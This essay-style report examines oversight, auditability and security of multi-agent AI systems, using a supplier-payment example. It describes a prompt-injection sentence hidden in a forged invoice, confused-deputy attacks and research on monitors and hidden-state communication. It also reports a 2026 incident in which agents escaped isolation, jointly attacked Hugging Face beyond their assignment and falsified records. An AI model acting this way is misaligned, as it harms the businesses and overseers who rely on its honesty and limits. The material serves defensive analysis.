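Some of its other scenarios concern human approval. A person who approves "Schedule follow-up emails" may not see that the task uses five tools, including a query over 50,000 customer records. A workflow with five agents can also turn one operation into five approval requests, and people who receive too many may click "approve" without reading. The payment company could then have a complete set of human approvals even though nobody had looked at the bank account.

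The company could avoid scattered records by attaching the invoice number to every message and tool call and having each agent record which message prompted its action. This gets harder when different companies run the agents, because each company may hold only part of the trace. Nian and colleagues list combining such partial records into one verdict as an unsolved problem. A single agent leaves fewer logs to join, though its tools may still keep records on other companies' systems.

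### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties on records and oversight to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The Act doesn't list paying suppliers as a high-risk use, so these duties probably wouldn't cover the payment company. A company that used the same kind of team to screen job applicants would have these duties once the high-risk rules apply.

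Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

None of these articles requires more than one agent. Article 14 comes closest. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement applies to the human reviewers, regardless of how the software is designed. A single agent with complete logs and effective human control could comply with these articles, while a multi-agent system that deletes its messages might not.

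In their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7, US bank regulators also asked banks to document a model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works, and to have it challenged by competent people with some independence from its developers. A checker agent written by the payer's developers and running on the same model wouldn't provide that independence.

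## Do the written messages show why the system acted?

The record of the wrong payment contains a message from the matcher to the checker reporting that the account and amount matched. If the checker received nothing else, the missing date explains its decision. The message doesn't show why the matcher left the date out. Even if the matcher had given a reason, such as "the account change looks routine", that reason might not have affected what it passed on.

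Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the output. Most research on faithfulness is about the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The model still has the original request when it answers, so it can write out its reasoning and then give the answer it would have given without it. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) raises the same problem for agents, whose stated plans and reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that didn't determine the outcome.

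A handoff is therefore better evidence than a chain of thought only if the harness gives the receiving agent nothing else. If the checker also reads the invoice and the earlier conversation, the matcher's message is one of several inputs, and someone has to test whether it affected the checker's output.

### Changing the text to see whether the answer changes

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several tests that later studies still use. In one, researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and ask for the answer immediately. In another, they add a mistake to one step and let the model continue. In a third, they replace the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

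Suppose a payment agent writes that the account number is new, that nobody has phoned the supplier, and that it will therefore hold the invoice. If it still holds the invoice after a tester deletes the first two statements, it didn't need those written statements to reach its decision.

In the 2023 experiments, models' answers depended heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and very little for others. The dependence was strongest for two sets of reasoning problems, AQuA and LogiQA, perhaps because the models couldn't solve these without writing out the steps. The accompanying summary, *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, also reports that larger and more capable models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. If that is because they need to write out fewer steps, the text might have no effect on how they handle a routine task such as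 an invoice.

If the answer stays the same in these tests, the written reasoning may still be accurate, because a model may compare two account numbers internally and also describe the comparison correctly. A changed answer shows that the text had some effect, but the text may still omit something else that mattered.

Hint tests check for such omissions. Researchers add a hint to the request that shouldn't affect the answer, such as a user's guess. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Its test takes answers that failed a hint test, replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots, and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. The same text can therefore fail one test and pass the other, so a company should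 ask which test supports any claim of faithfulness.

*Breaking the Chain* (2026) comes closest to testing a handoff. A model reads an input $X$, writes an intermediate structure $M$, such as a checklist, and then gives a decision $Y$. The tester keeps $X$ fixed and replaces $M$ with an edited version, $M^*$, that implies a specific new decision, $Y^*$. A model that uses the checklist should switch to $Y^*$. This is more informative than adding an arbitrary mistake, which may be too minor to change the right answer.

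The payment company could run this test on its team by changing "account matches" to "account changed four days ago" in the matcher's message and restarting the checker. It could do the same with a single agent's reasoning, but only if the model's provider lets the company edit that text and continue from the edit.

### Answering subquestions in separate contexts

The early evidence that separate contexts improve faithfulness comes from *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). The paper compared three ways of prompting one model, a relative of Anthropic's Claude 1.3, to reason about multiple-choice questions.

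The first was an ordinary chain of thought. In the second, chain-of-thought decomposition, the model wrote and answered a series of subquestions in one context. For example, to decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes and answers subquestions about when each band formed, then compares the years. In the third, factored decomposition, the model used the same format but answered each subquestion in a fresh context without the original question. It then received the original question again, along with all the subquestions and answers, and chose a final answer.

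The researchers used 300 questions from each of four collections, covering general knowledge, elementary science and common misconceptions.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an added mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
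| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

The sensitivity score is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. With separate contexts, the model relied more on what it had written, and a wrong suggestion influenced it much less. The reasoning samples never mentioned the suggestion, so whenever the suggestion changed an answer, the reasoning left out a cause of that answer.

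The middle column helps separate the effect of writing subquestions and answers, which a single agent can also do, from the effect of using separate contexts. The question-and-answer format accounted for most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes, but it did not protect the model from the suggestion, which lowered accuracy more than it did with an ordinary chain of thought. Separate contexts provided that protection, but they also caused nearly all of the 4.2-point loss in accuracy.

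Suppose a forger writes in a covering letter that the company has already verified the new account. An agent given only the question "When did this supplier's account last change?" never sees the letter, so the letter can't influence its answer. The agent that makes the final decision may still see it, as in this experiment, which is probably one reason some influence remained.

Separation also caused some of the errors. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that was unanswerable without the missing context, then repeated it instead of fixing it.

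The experiment tested one 2023 model on only four sets of questions. A second kind of bias, in which every worked example had "A" as the correct answer, barely affected any of the three methods. The study therefore supports using separate contexts to defend against misleading material in the request, but it doesn't show that teams in general explain their actions more accurately.

### Hints and reasoning models

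Since then, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave hint tests to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and information about how a grader would score the answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites earlier tests that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

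The training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. But the exact percentages are uncertain, because the overall rate varied by 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same cases in three ways. For hints in which a user suggested the answer, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Models acknowledged "consistency" hints, which present an answer as one the model has already given, only 35.5% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of hint. The situation is similar when one model plays every role in a single conversation, because the checker's turn follows a conclusion the same model wrote as the matcher. The tests didn't involve roles, so this similarity is only a reason to check whether the checker's turn acknowledges relying on the matcher's conclusion.

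Young also searched for keywords that acknowledge the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. He concludes that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that answers are usually short and may omit most of the reasoning, whether or not it mentions the hint.

Either way, the gap matters for teams because a handoff message is more like an answer than like thinking text. If the matcher's thinking mentions the covering letter but its message to the checker doesn't, a record of the messages alone won't show the letter's influence. A log of only the team's handoffs could therefore reveal less about why it acted than a log of a single agent's thinking.

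### How readable the reasoning is

An auditor may not need a complete explanation. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a monitor can use the reasoning to detect something of interest. If a payment agent writes "nobody answered the phone, so I'll pay anyway", that sentence is useful to a monitor even if the agent would have paid without writing it.

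*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes two measures of a model's written reasoning. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. A language model grades both, and it gave several leading models high scores in October 2025. But a well-written justification could score high on both even if it had no effect on the answer.

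Other evaluations change something in the task and check whether a monitor notices that the change influenced the model. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the score for one question as

$$\min\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z \mid X=1, Y=1]}{R_{\text{effect}}},\ 1\right)$$

where $X=1$ means that the tester made the change, $Y=1$ that the model passed the task, and $Z=1$ that the monitor attributed the result to the change. $R_{\text{effect}}$ is the smallest share of successes that the change must have caused. Suppose the model passes 40% of the time without a hint and 80% with it. At least half of the successes with the hint are then due to the hint, so $R_{\text{effect}}$ is 0.5. A monitor that flags 40% of those successes scores $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$. A monitor that flags every run scores 1, so the number means little without a separate count of false alarms.

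These evaluations can also compare monitors that see only the agent's reasoning, only its actions, or everything. The payment company could use this comparison to learn how much the reasoning adds to a good log of tool calls.

OpenAI's September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. For most output lengths, monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The decline seems to be recent, because the blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, described that earlier model's monitorability as mostly similar to that of its predecessors.

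OpenAI says most of its evidence that Astra could evade monitors comes from tests in which researchers told it to. The company also reports that Astra broke safety and security rules less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests.

Using several agents doesn't solve this problem. If all four payment agents ran on a model whose reasoning was hard to monitor, each agent's chain of thought would be hard to monitor. The company could still read their handoffs and tool calls, which become more valuable as the reasoning becomes harder to follow.

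### Passing hidden states instead of messages

Even the messages between agents may stop being readable. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, a method in which agents exchange a model's internal numerical representations and only the last agent writes text.

At each step, a language model normally computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, uses it to choose one token, and starts the next step from that token. LatentMAS doesn't choose a token. It converts the hidden state $h$ directly into the next input,

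$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}W_{\text{in}}$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$ is the matrix that turns tokens into inputs, $W_{\text{out}}$ turns hidden states into scores for possible tokens, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest available substitute for undoing a matrix. The conversion is necessary because hidden states don't look like ordinary inputs. It raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 percentage points on three tasks.

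An agent repeats this for a fixed number of steps, usually 40 to 80 for the best results. The harness then puts the agent's KV cache, which stores the results for everything it has processed, in front of the next agent's cache. The next agent can use this material as if it had processed it itself. Zou and colleagues prove that the next agent receives everything without loss, but their proof doesn't cover what a person can read.

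The method needs no training, but it needs access to the model's internals. In its basic form, it also requires the agents' models to have layers of the same shape. It therefore suits a team of agents that all run the same open model, but most teams that use a commercial API can't use it.

In tests on nine sets of questions about mathematics, science, medicine and programming, LatentMAS used 70.8% fewer output tokens than a text team whose agents worked in sequence, and 83.7% fewer than one whose specialists reported to a summariser. It was about four times as fast as either team. The often-quoted 14.6% gain in accuracy is over a single model. The reported gain over the text team working in sequence was 2.8%, and the published tables for the Qwen3 models show an average gain of about 1.5 percentage points.

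Although LatentMAS removes much of the overhead of a team's messages, it was still slower than the single model in 21 of those 24 sequential tests.

If the payment team worked this way, an auditor could read the invoice, any tool calls and the payer's final text. The matcher's message would be a block of numbers, and nobody could tell by reading it whether it contained the date of the account change. The team would still have four roles, but the record of their messages would be about as uninformative as an answer-only student's record.

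One compromise is to let agents reason in text but pass only the cache. When Zou and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, it scored lower than the ordinary text team on all three tasks, for example 71.2% against 75.0% on medical questions. In that test, at least, keeping the reasoning readable meant losing the gain in accuracy.

### What a debug mode can show

LatentMAS has a debug mode in which each agent also writes a text response from the same context for people to read. The next agent still receives only the numbers. Zou and colleagues checked 100 of these texts by hand. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the agents' final answer was correct, and wrong in 18 of the 20 where the final answer was wrong. They conclude that the text faithfully reflects the hidden reasoning.

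That conclusion is too strong, because the text and the answer both tend to be correct on easy questions and to contain errors on hard ones, whether or not the text describes the hidden states.

Their example of a traced error has the same weakness. In the question, a doll "costs as much as 3 action figures and one red car costs 4 dollars." Both the refiner's debug text and the final answer include the price of a car in the price of the doll. But the sentence is easy to misread this way, so the last agent could have made the mistake without the refiner.

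Swapping the hidden message gives better evidence. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, gave the last agent in LatentMAS either no message, the real one, or one the earlier agents had produced for a different problem. If the last agent relies on the content, a message from a different problem shouldn't help. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points.

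| Model and benchmark | Real message compared with none | Wrong problem's message compared with none | Real message compared with wrong problem's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

On MATH-500, more than half of the benefit remained when the message was about another problem. The last agent was apparently responding partly to the presence of a message rather than its content. Similarly, the payer in the payment team would approve more of the right invoices after receiving any note from the checker, even one about a different invoice.

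The samples were small, with 40 to 100 problems per test, and several of the differences could be chance. Zhang and Emu also tried a message that the last agent generated for itself. Their figures imply that Qwen3-8B scored about eight points lower on MATH-500 with this message, which was about the right problem, than with a message about the wrong problem. That is hard to believe and probably reflects a test with 40 problems and one run of each. The method is still sound, and the company could use it on written messages too.

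Other researchers are building on the approach. *SkillMem* (2026) uses LatentMAS as its base system, and *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes two further methods, Interlat and RecursiveMAS, that pass hidden states between agents. A company that wants readable handoffs should therefore require them rather than assume that every team has them.

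### Testing a team before and after distillation

No published study seems to measure faithfulness in a team and then in the student distilled from it. In the AgentArk experiments, Luo and colleagues graded how coherent the students' reasoning was, but not whether their answers depended on it. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) comes closer in method. It cuts, rewords and replaces the reasoning behind individual answers to study how further training affects a model, but it doesn't study teams.

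A suitable experiment would start with a team of agents that have real roles and separate contexts and run on an open model. Researchers would train one student on the team's full traces and another on its answers alone. To separate the effect of the team from the effect of extra training, they would train a third on traces that a single copy of the same open model wrote. They would also test the student model before any training.

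Testers would then give every system the same new cases. In the payment example, they would change the matcher's finding so that it implied a different decision. For the team, they would edit the message at the handoff. For a student that writes out the roles, they would edit the section labelled "matcher" and let the student continue from there. They would also add a misleading covering letter to some invoices, then record how often the letter changed the decision and how often the text mentioned the letter. The answer-only student has no text to edit, but testers could still measure the letter's effect on its decisions.

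Researchers would need to account for accuracy, because if the cases are easier for the student, it may depend less on its text for that reason alone. The experiment wouldn't have to be large. About 290 cases per system would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of decisions that follow an edit, at the usual 5% significance level.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested a model that answered subquestions in one context, which resembles a student that writes every role in one context. Their results suggest that such a student would probably respond to edits almost as often as the team, but a misleading letter would influence it much more.

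## Does splitting roles limit what any one agent can do?

A misleading letter does much less damage if the agent that reads it can't pay anyone. Companies split roles this way long before they had software agents. One employee approves a purchase and another pays for it, so a thief has to fool or bribe both. Security specialists call this separation of duties, which means that no single party can carry out every step of a sensitive action.

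### Two keys

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder recommended protecting information with a mechanism that needs two keys. Their reason, which Shostack quotes in *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege*, is that different people, organisations or programs can each keep one key, so a single accident, lie or dishonest employee can't unlock it.

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) applies the idea to business records. In its purchasing example, different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. The books should then match what happened, unless some of these people conspire. A company can instead apply the rule to each transaction rather than each person, so that a clerk may prepare one voucher and issue the cheque for another, but not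 do both for the same voucher.

The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, includes separation of duties as control AC-5. It requires an organisation to identify the duties that need separating and to define access rights that support the separation, so writing different job descriptions is not enough to meet it.

Separation works only if each party has its own credentials, because an approver and a payer who share a password can each do both jobs. Something outside both parties must check the credentials and be able to refuse the action. Neither party may have a way around that check, such as an administrator account that lets the payer edit the approval record. For this reason, under Clark and Wilson's rules, no one who can certify a procedure for changing the books may run it.

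### Role labels and real boundaries

Suppose the payment company gives an agent the prompt "You are the checker and must not make payments", but runs it with the same bank credentials as the payer. The prompt makes a payment by the checker less likely, but the bank would still accept one. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, which makes it the unit of accountability. By that definition, a team of agents is a single principal if the bank issues one key for all of them.

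Splitting roles limits what each agent can do when the harness gives each role its own credentials, tools and context. The credentials determine which requests other systems will accept from the agent, the tools determine what it can attempt, and the context determines which text can influence it. These limits hold even when all the roles run on one model, as long as only calls from the role that makes payments have access to the bank.

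Suppose a forger hides a sentence in an invoice telling any AI system to treat the account as verified and pay today. Planting text to make a model act on it is called prompt injection. In a properly separated team, the reader may obey the sentence, but it can pass on only a name, an account, an amount and an order number, so the sentence never reaches the payer. At worst, the reader passes on false values, which the matcher then compares with the purchase order.

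If the company lets the agent that reads invoices also make payments, a deceptive sentence in an invoice reaches an agent that has the bank credentials. Deceiving that agent once is then enough to move the money.

Training that agent to write sections labelled "reader", "matcher", "checker" and "payer" doesn't restore the boundary, because the bank receives the same credentials whatever label precedes the call. The hidden sentence also stays in the context while the model writes the checker's section, and may lead it to write "account verified" there. If the harness releases the money when it finds those words, the forger has in effect approved the payment.

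Instructions to keep things separate within one context are unreliable in other tasks too. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites tests in which agents summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, despite explicit instructions to protect it.

### What a check needs to know

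Separate credentials show which agent is asking to pay, but not whether the payment should be allowed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system should decide this each time an agent tries to use a tool, instead of granting broad access at the start. The paper, a review of 89 sources, describes each attempt as a tuple (an ordered list) of seven fields. The table shows its flight-booking example next to the forged \$40,000 invoice, with an assumed limit of \$50,000 per payment.

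| Field | Booking a flight | Paying the forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | User, operator, orchestrating agent, booking agent | Finance manager, company, checker, payer |
| Operation | Charge a credit card | Send a transfer |
| Target | Payment service | Bank |
| Arguments | \$847, the user's card, the airline | \$40,000, the new account |
| Delegated scope | A flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, for at most \$1,500 | Cleared invoices up to \$50,000, with a phone call if the account changed within a week |
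| Time and session | Session began three minutes ago, with no earlier payment | Account changed four days ago |
| Provenance (where the request came from) | User's request, delegation record, search results | Invoice, supplier record, no phone call |

A check that covers only the credentials, operation, target and amount approves the forged payment. It catches the forgery only if it also compares the scope with the date of the account change and the missing phone call. Surapani and colleagues offer the tuple as a shared vocabulary, not a formal model. They found no existing standard or combination of standards that covers everything a system would need to apply it.

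### How authority grows as agents pass it on

A team has more handoffs than a single agent, and a restriction on the task can be lost at each one. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an orchestrating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance agent without telling it that the task was read-only. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through.

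The finance agent in this example is a "confused deputy", a party with authority that uses it on behalf of someone who has none. The orchestrator couldn't pay anyone itself, but it got the payment made by asking the finance agent. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible to this, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

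The standard defence is attenuation, where each agent passes on less authority than it received. Biscuit tokens, a type of digital permit, let an agent add conditions such as "this invoice only" but not remove any. An orchestrator with a read-only token would therefore be unable to pass on payment rights. This works only if the finance agent has no permanent payment rights of its own.

Splitting a task among agents doesn't automatically narrow each agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues rated three designs, including Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, and none narrowed authority when one agent passed work to another. In Bedrock, an agent that receives a subtask works with the permissions the company gave to its role, whatever the user originally asked for.

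Agents can also keep their authority after the need for it ends. A token may remain valid after the user cancels the task, and if the company shuts down an agent, the agents it launched may keep running.

A single agent has fewer handoffs, but if it inherits all of a team's tools, it can combine everything the team could read. For example, an agent that can read a person's calendar, email and location may work out facts that none of these sources contains alone. Permission checks on each tool don't prevent this, and Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits the combined use of information to what the task requires.

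### Where a check can sit

Developers can train a model to give its operator's instructions priority over text in a document. This reduces bad requests but can't guarantee that none remain, so Surapani and colleagues leave the final decision to a program outside the model. They compare six places for such a program, four of which matter most for the payment company.

| Place | What it can check | What it can miss |
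|---|---|---|
| Harness | The whole task, including where the account number came from | Calls that bypass the harness |
| Wrapper around the payment tool | The amount and account in each request | Earlier steps in the task |
| Gateway in front of the payment service | Credentials and rules for each account | Whether untrusted text led to the request |
| The payment service itself | Whether the caller may make this type of transfer | The people and agents behind the caller |

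Checks near the agent can use more information about the task, but checks near the money are harder to bypass, so the paper recommends using several.

Their most detailed example involves just one agent, which summarises a user's meetings for the week. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent tries to retrieve the salary record and then to send an email. The external check blocks both calls because the task allowed only reading the calendar and because the requests came from untrusted text, so it doesn't have to detect that the invitation is an attack.

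The example is an illustration, not an experiment. Tests in which Aegis intercepted real tool calls are better evidence that such checks can work.

### One agent behind a gate

The payment company could therefore use a single agent and keep the bank credentials in a separate program, the gate. The agent reads the invoice and submits a request to pay it. The gate looks up the supplier's account itself, ignoring any account number in the agent's request. If the account changed within the past week, the gate blocks payment until an employee has recorded a phone call to the supplier. This would have stopped the \$40,000 payment even if the forger had fooled the agent.

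For rules that a program can test, this design keeps most of the protection that separate roles provide, and it can protect better than a team whose checker is a language model. A hidden sentence could mislead both the checker and the payer if both receive it, but it can't change the result of comparing two dates. For one agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, Surapani and colleagues consider verified identity and an external check essential, and explicit delegation and attenuation less urgent. The case for this design rests on reasoning about how it works, and their review includes no published experiment that measures how much of a team's protection a gate preserves.

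The protection disappears if the agent controls the information that the gate relies on. If the single agent inherits the team's right to update supplier records and log phone calls, a forger could trick it into changing the account, recording a call that never happened, and then requesting a payment that would pass the gate. When the company combines the team's tools, it should leave these two rights with an employee or a separate agent.

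A gate also can't replace judgement. If a dishonest supplier sends a \$900 invoice for work it never did, the invoice passes every rule because the account is old and the amount is small. Someone has to notice that the work didn't happen, and a second reviewer may help if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

Secrets are harder to protect than money. A payment gate wouldn't stop a single agent from revealing in an email which suppliers are under investigation. The company would also need a check on outgoing messages, and that check would have to evaluate ordinary language instead of an amount and a date. Keeping the list of suppliers in a separate agent's context is simpler.

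Surapani and colleagues recommend that an agent should lose the right to take consequential actions once it has read untrusted text, until something outside the agent authorises the action again. A payment agent reads untrusted text on every job, so every payment would need fresh authorisation. The researchers would have a person approve every payment, but approval fatigue would make that unreliable at high volume. A reasonable compromise is for the gate to approve routine payments and for a person to review large payments and payments to new accounts.

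### What splitting costs

Separate roles create their own failures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organisation controls them all. Their 2026 report describes how such teams fail and what might help.

Errors can spread because agents tend to accept what earlier agents give them. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Reid and colleagues recommend fixed fields instead of free text for handoffs so that a program can detect a missing value, although it can't detect a plausible but wrong account number.

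Other failures occur between roles. Each agent may do its part correctly while none checks the result against the original task. In another study that the report cites, about a third of multi-agent system failures involved miscoordination, such as an agent withholding information or not asking for clarification. The matcher, for example, didn't pass on the date of the account change.

Fixing those gaps can weaken the boundary. If the company sent the full invoice and conversation to every agent, no date would get lost, but the forger's hidden sentence would also reach the payer. A better handoff adds a field for the date of the last account change and still leaves out the invoice's free text. Someone has to decide in advance which facts each role needs, and will sometimes get this wrong.

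Some failures appear only when agents interact. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share files and a group chat. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

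Permissions can combine in a similar way. If two payers may each send up to \$50,000, they could pay an \$80,000 invoice in two halves without either exceeding its limit. Testing each payer separately wouldn't reveal this, so the gate has to add up all payments for the same invoice.

The two reports are more useful for learning what can go wrong than how often it does, and they don't compare teams with single agents on the same work. Interviews with companies for the 2026 report also showed that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare. Customer-facing systems with several stages often had only one agent active at a time and passed on the full context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding. The payment team works in a similar fixed sequence, so these failures should be less of a problem for it than for agents that talk freely over many rounds.

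### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

Separation of duties assumes that the parties don't conspire. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and intended to keep them isolated from each other. They did not stay isolated, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the incident at OpenAI's offices.

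About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

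The agents divided the work among themselves and did things none could have done alone. Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Agents also joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignment. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent falsified part of its own record, though only on a small scale.

The investigation covered mainly one week of activity, some communication was missing from the data, and the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the removals weren't important to its conclusions, except where noted.

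The incident shows that separate sandboxes aren't enough to isolate agents that can all write to something they share. Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a state in which neither information nor control can flow between compartments, and a shared service can break it even if the service isn't meant for messages. The incident doesn't show how often agents would conspire in ordinary office work, because these agents were assigned to hack and many couldn't succeed honestly.

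Replacing the team with a single distilled agent doesn't remove this risk. A company might run 200 copies of that agent at once, all able to write to the same supplier records and shared folders. The gate should apply its limits to all the copies combined, and keep its rules and payment log where no copy can change them.

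## When is disagreement informative, and does it survive distillation?

Some invoices need judgement that a payment gate can't provide, and a second agent helps with those only if it catches what the first one misses.

### How often two checkers miss the same forgery

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share $p$ of forged invoices. The share that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

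where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the checkers err independently and 1 if they always miss the same invoices. If each misses 20%, independent checkers jointly miss 4%. At $\rho = 0.6$, they jointly miss $0.04 + 0.6 \times 0.16 = 13.6\%$. Once one checker has missed a forgery, the other then misses it 68% of the time.

Studies of language models rarely report $\rho$. They more often report how frequently two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured this in two collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

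Using models from different companies may not reduce shared errors much. In the 71-model collection, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by only two percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than an average pair. But in the larger collection, sharing a developer or an architecture mattered more than accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

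Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with the 38% expected from their preferences for particular answer letters. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 cases, which could be chance. The published totals imply a $\rho$ of very roughly 0.5 for Sonnet and 0.2 for Opus, though 46 questions are too few to tell whether the two values really differ. If two checkers each miss 20% of forgeries, a $\rho$ in this range would mean that both miss the same forgery about 7% to 12% of the time.

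A second copy of the same model is probably a worse checker. In Ding's main data, 53 people on a graduate course wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers per question. For 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who tried them, although a few of the answer keys may be mistaken. So if all the agents use the same model, rewriting the checker's instructions would leave many shared errors in place.

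High agreement can also make a team look more reliable than it is. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models labelled the causes of pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring chats and agreed with each other more than two human raters initially did. But the models' consensus matched the final human labels no better than the best single model did (0.57 against 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

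### How discussion removes disagreement

Agents that start with different answers often stop disagreeing once they read each other's messages. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate raised the share of unanimous decisions from 39.5% to 95.2% across 291 cases.

The agents don't always converge on the right answer. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) measured how often agents in the minority switched to the majority's answer in debates among copies of Qwen3-8B. Correct agents switched to a wrong majority's answer 43% of the time on GSM8K, 51% on MATH-500 and 42% on questions about common misconceptions. Wrong agents switched to a correct majority's answer 65–79% of the time, so conformity also corrects many mistakes. It does the most harm when most agents misread an invoice and one reads it correctly, because the company most needs the dissent then.

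Larger models conform less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), when all seven peers gave a wrong answer, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7% of the time, compared with 28% for models with at most four billion. One ally helped the large models slightly but did not help the small ones, which resisted reliably only when their allies approached a majority.

Agents can be misled by a persuasive argument as well as by a majority. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. They suggest that agents aren't equipped to resist persuasive but wrong reasoning.

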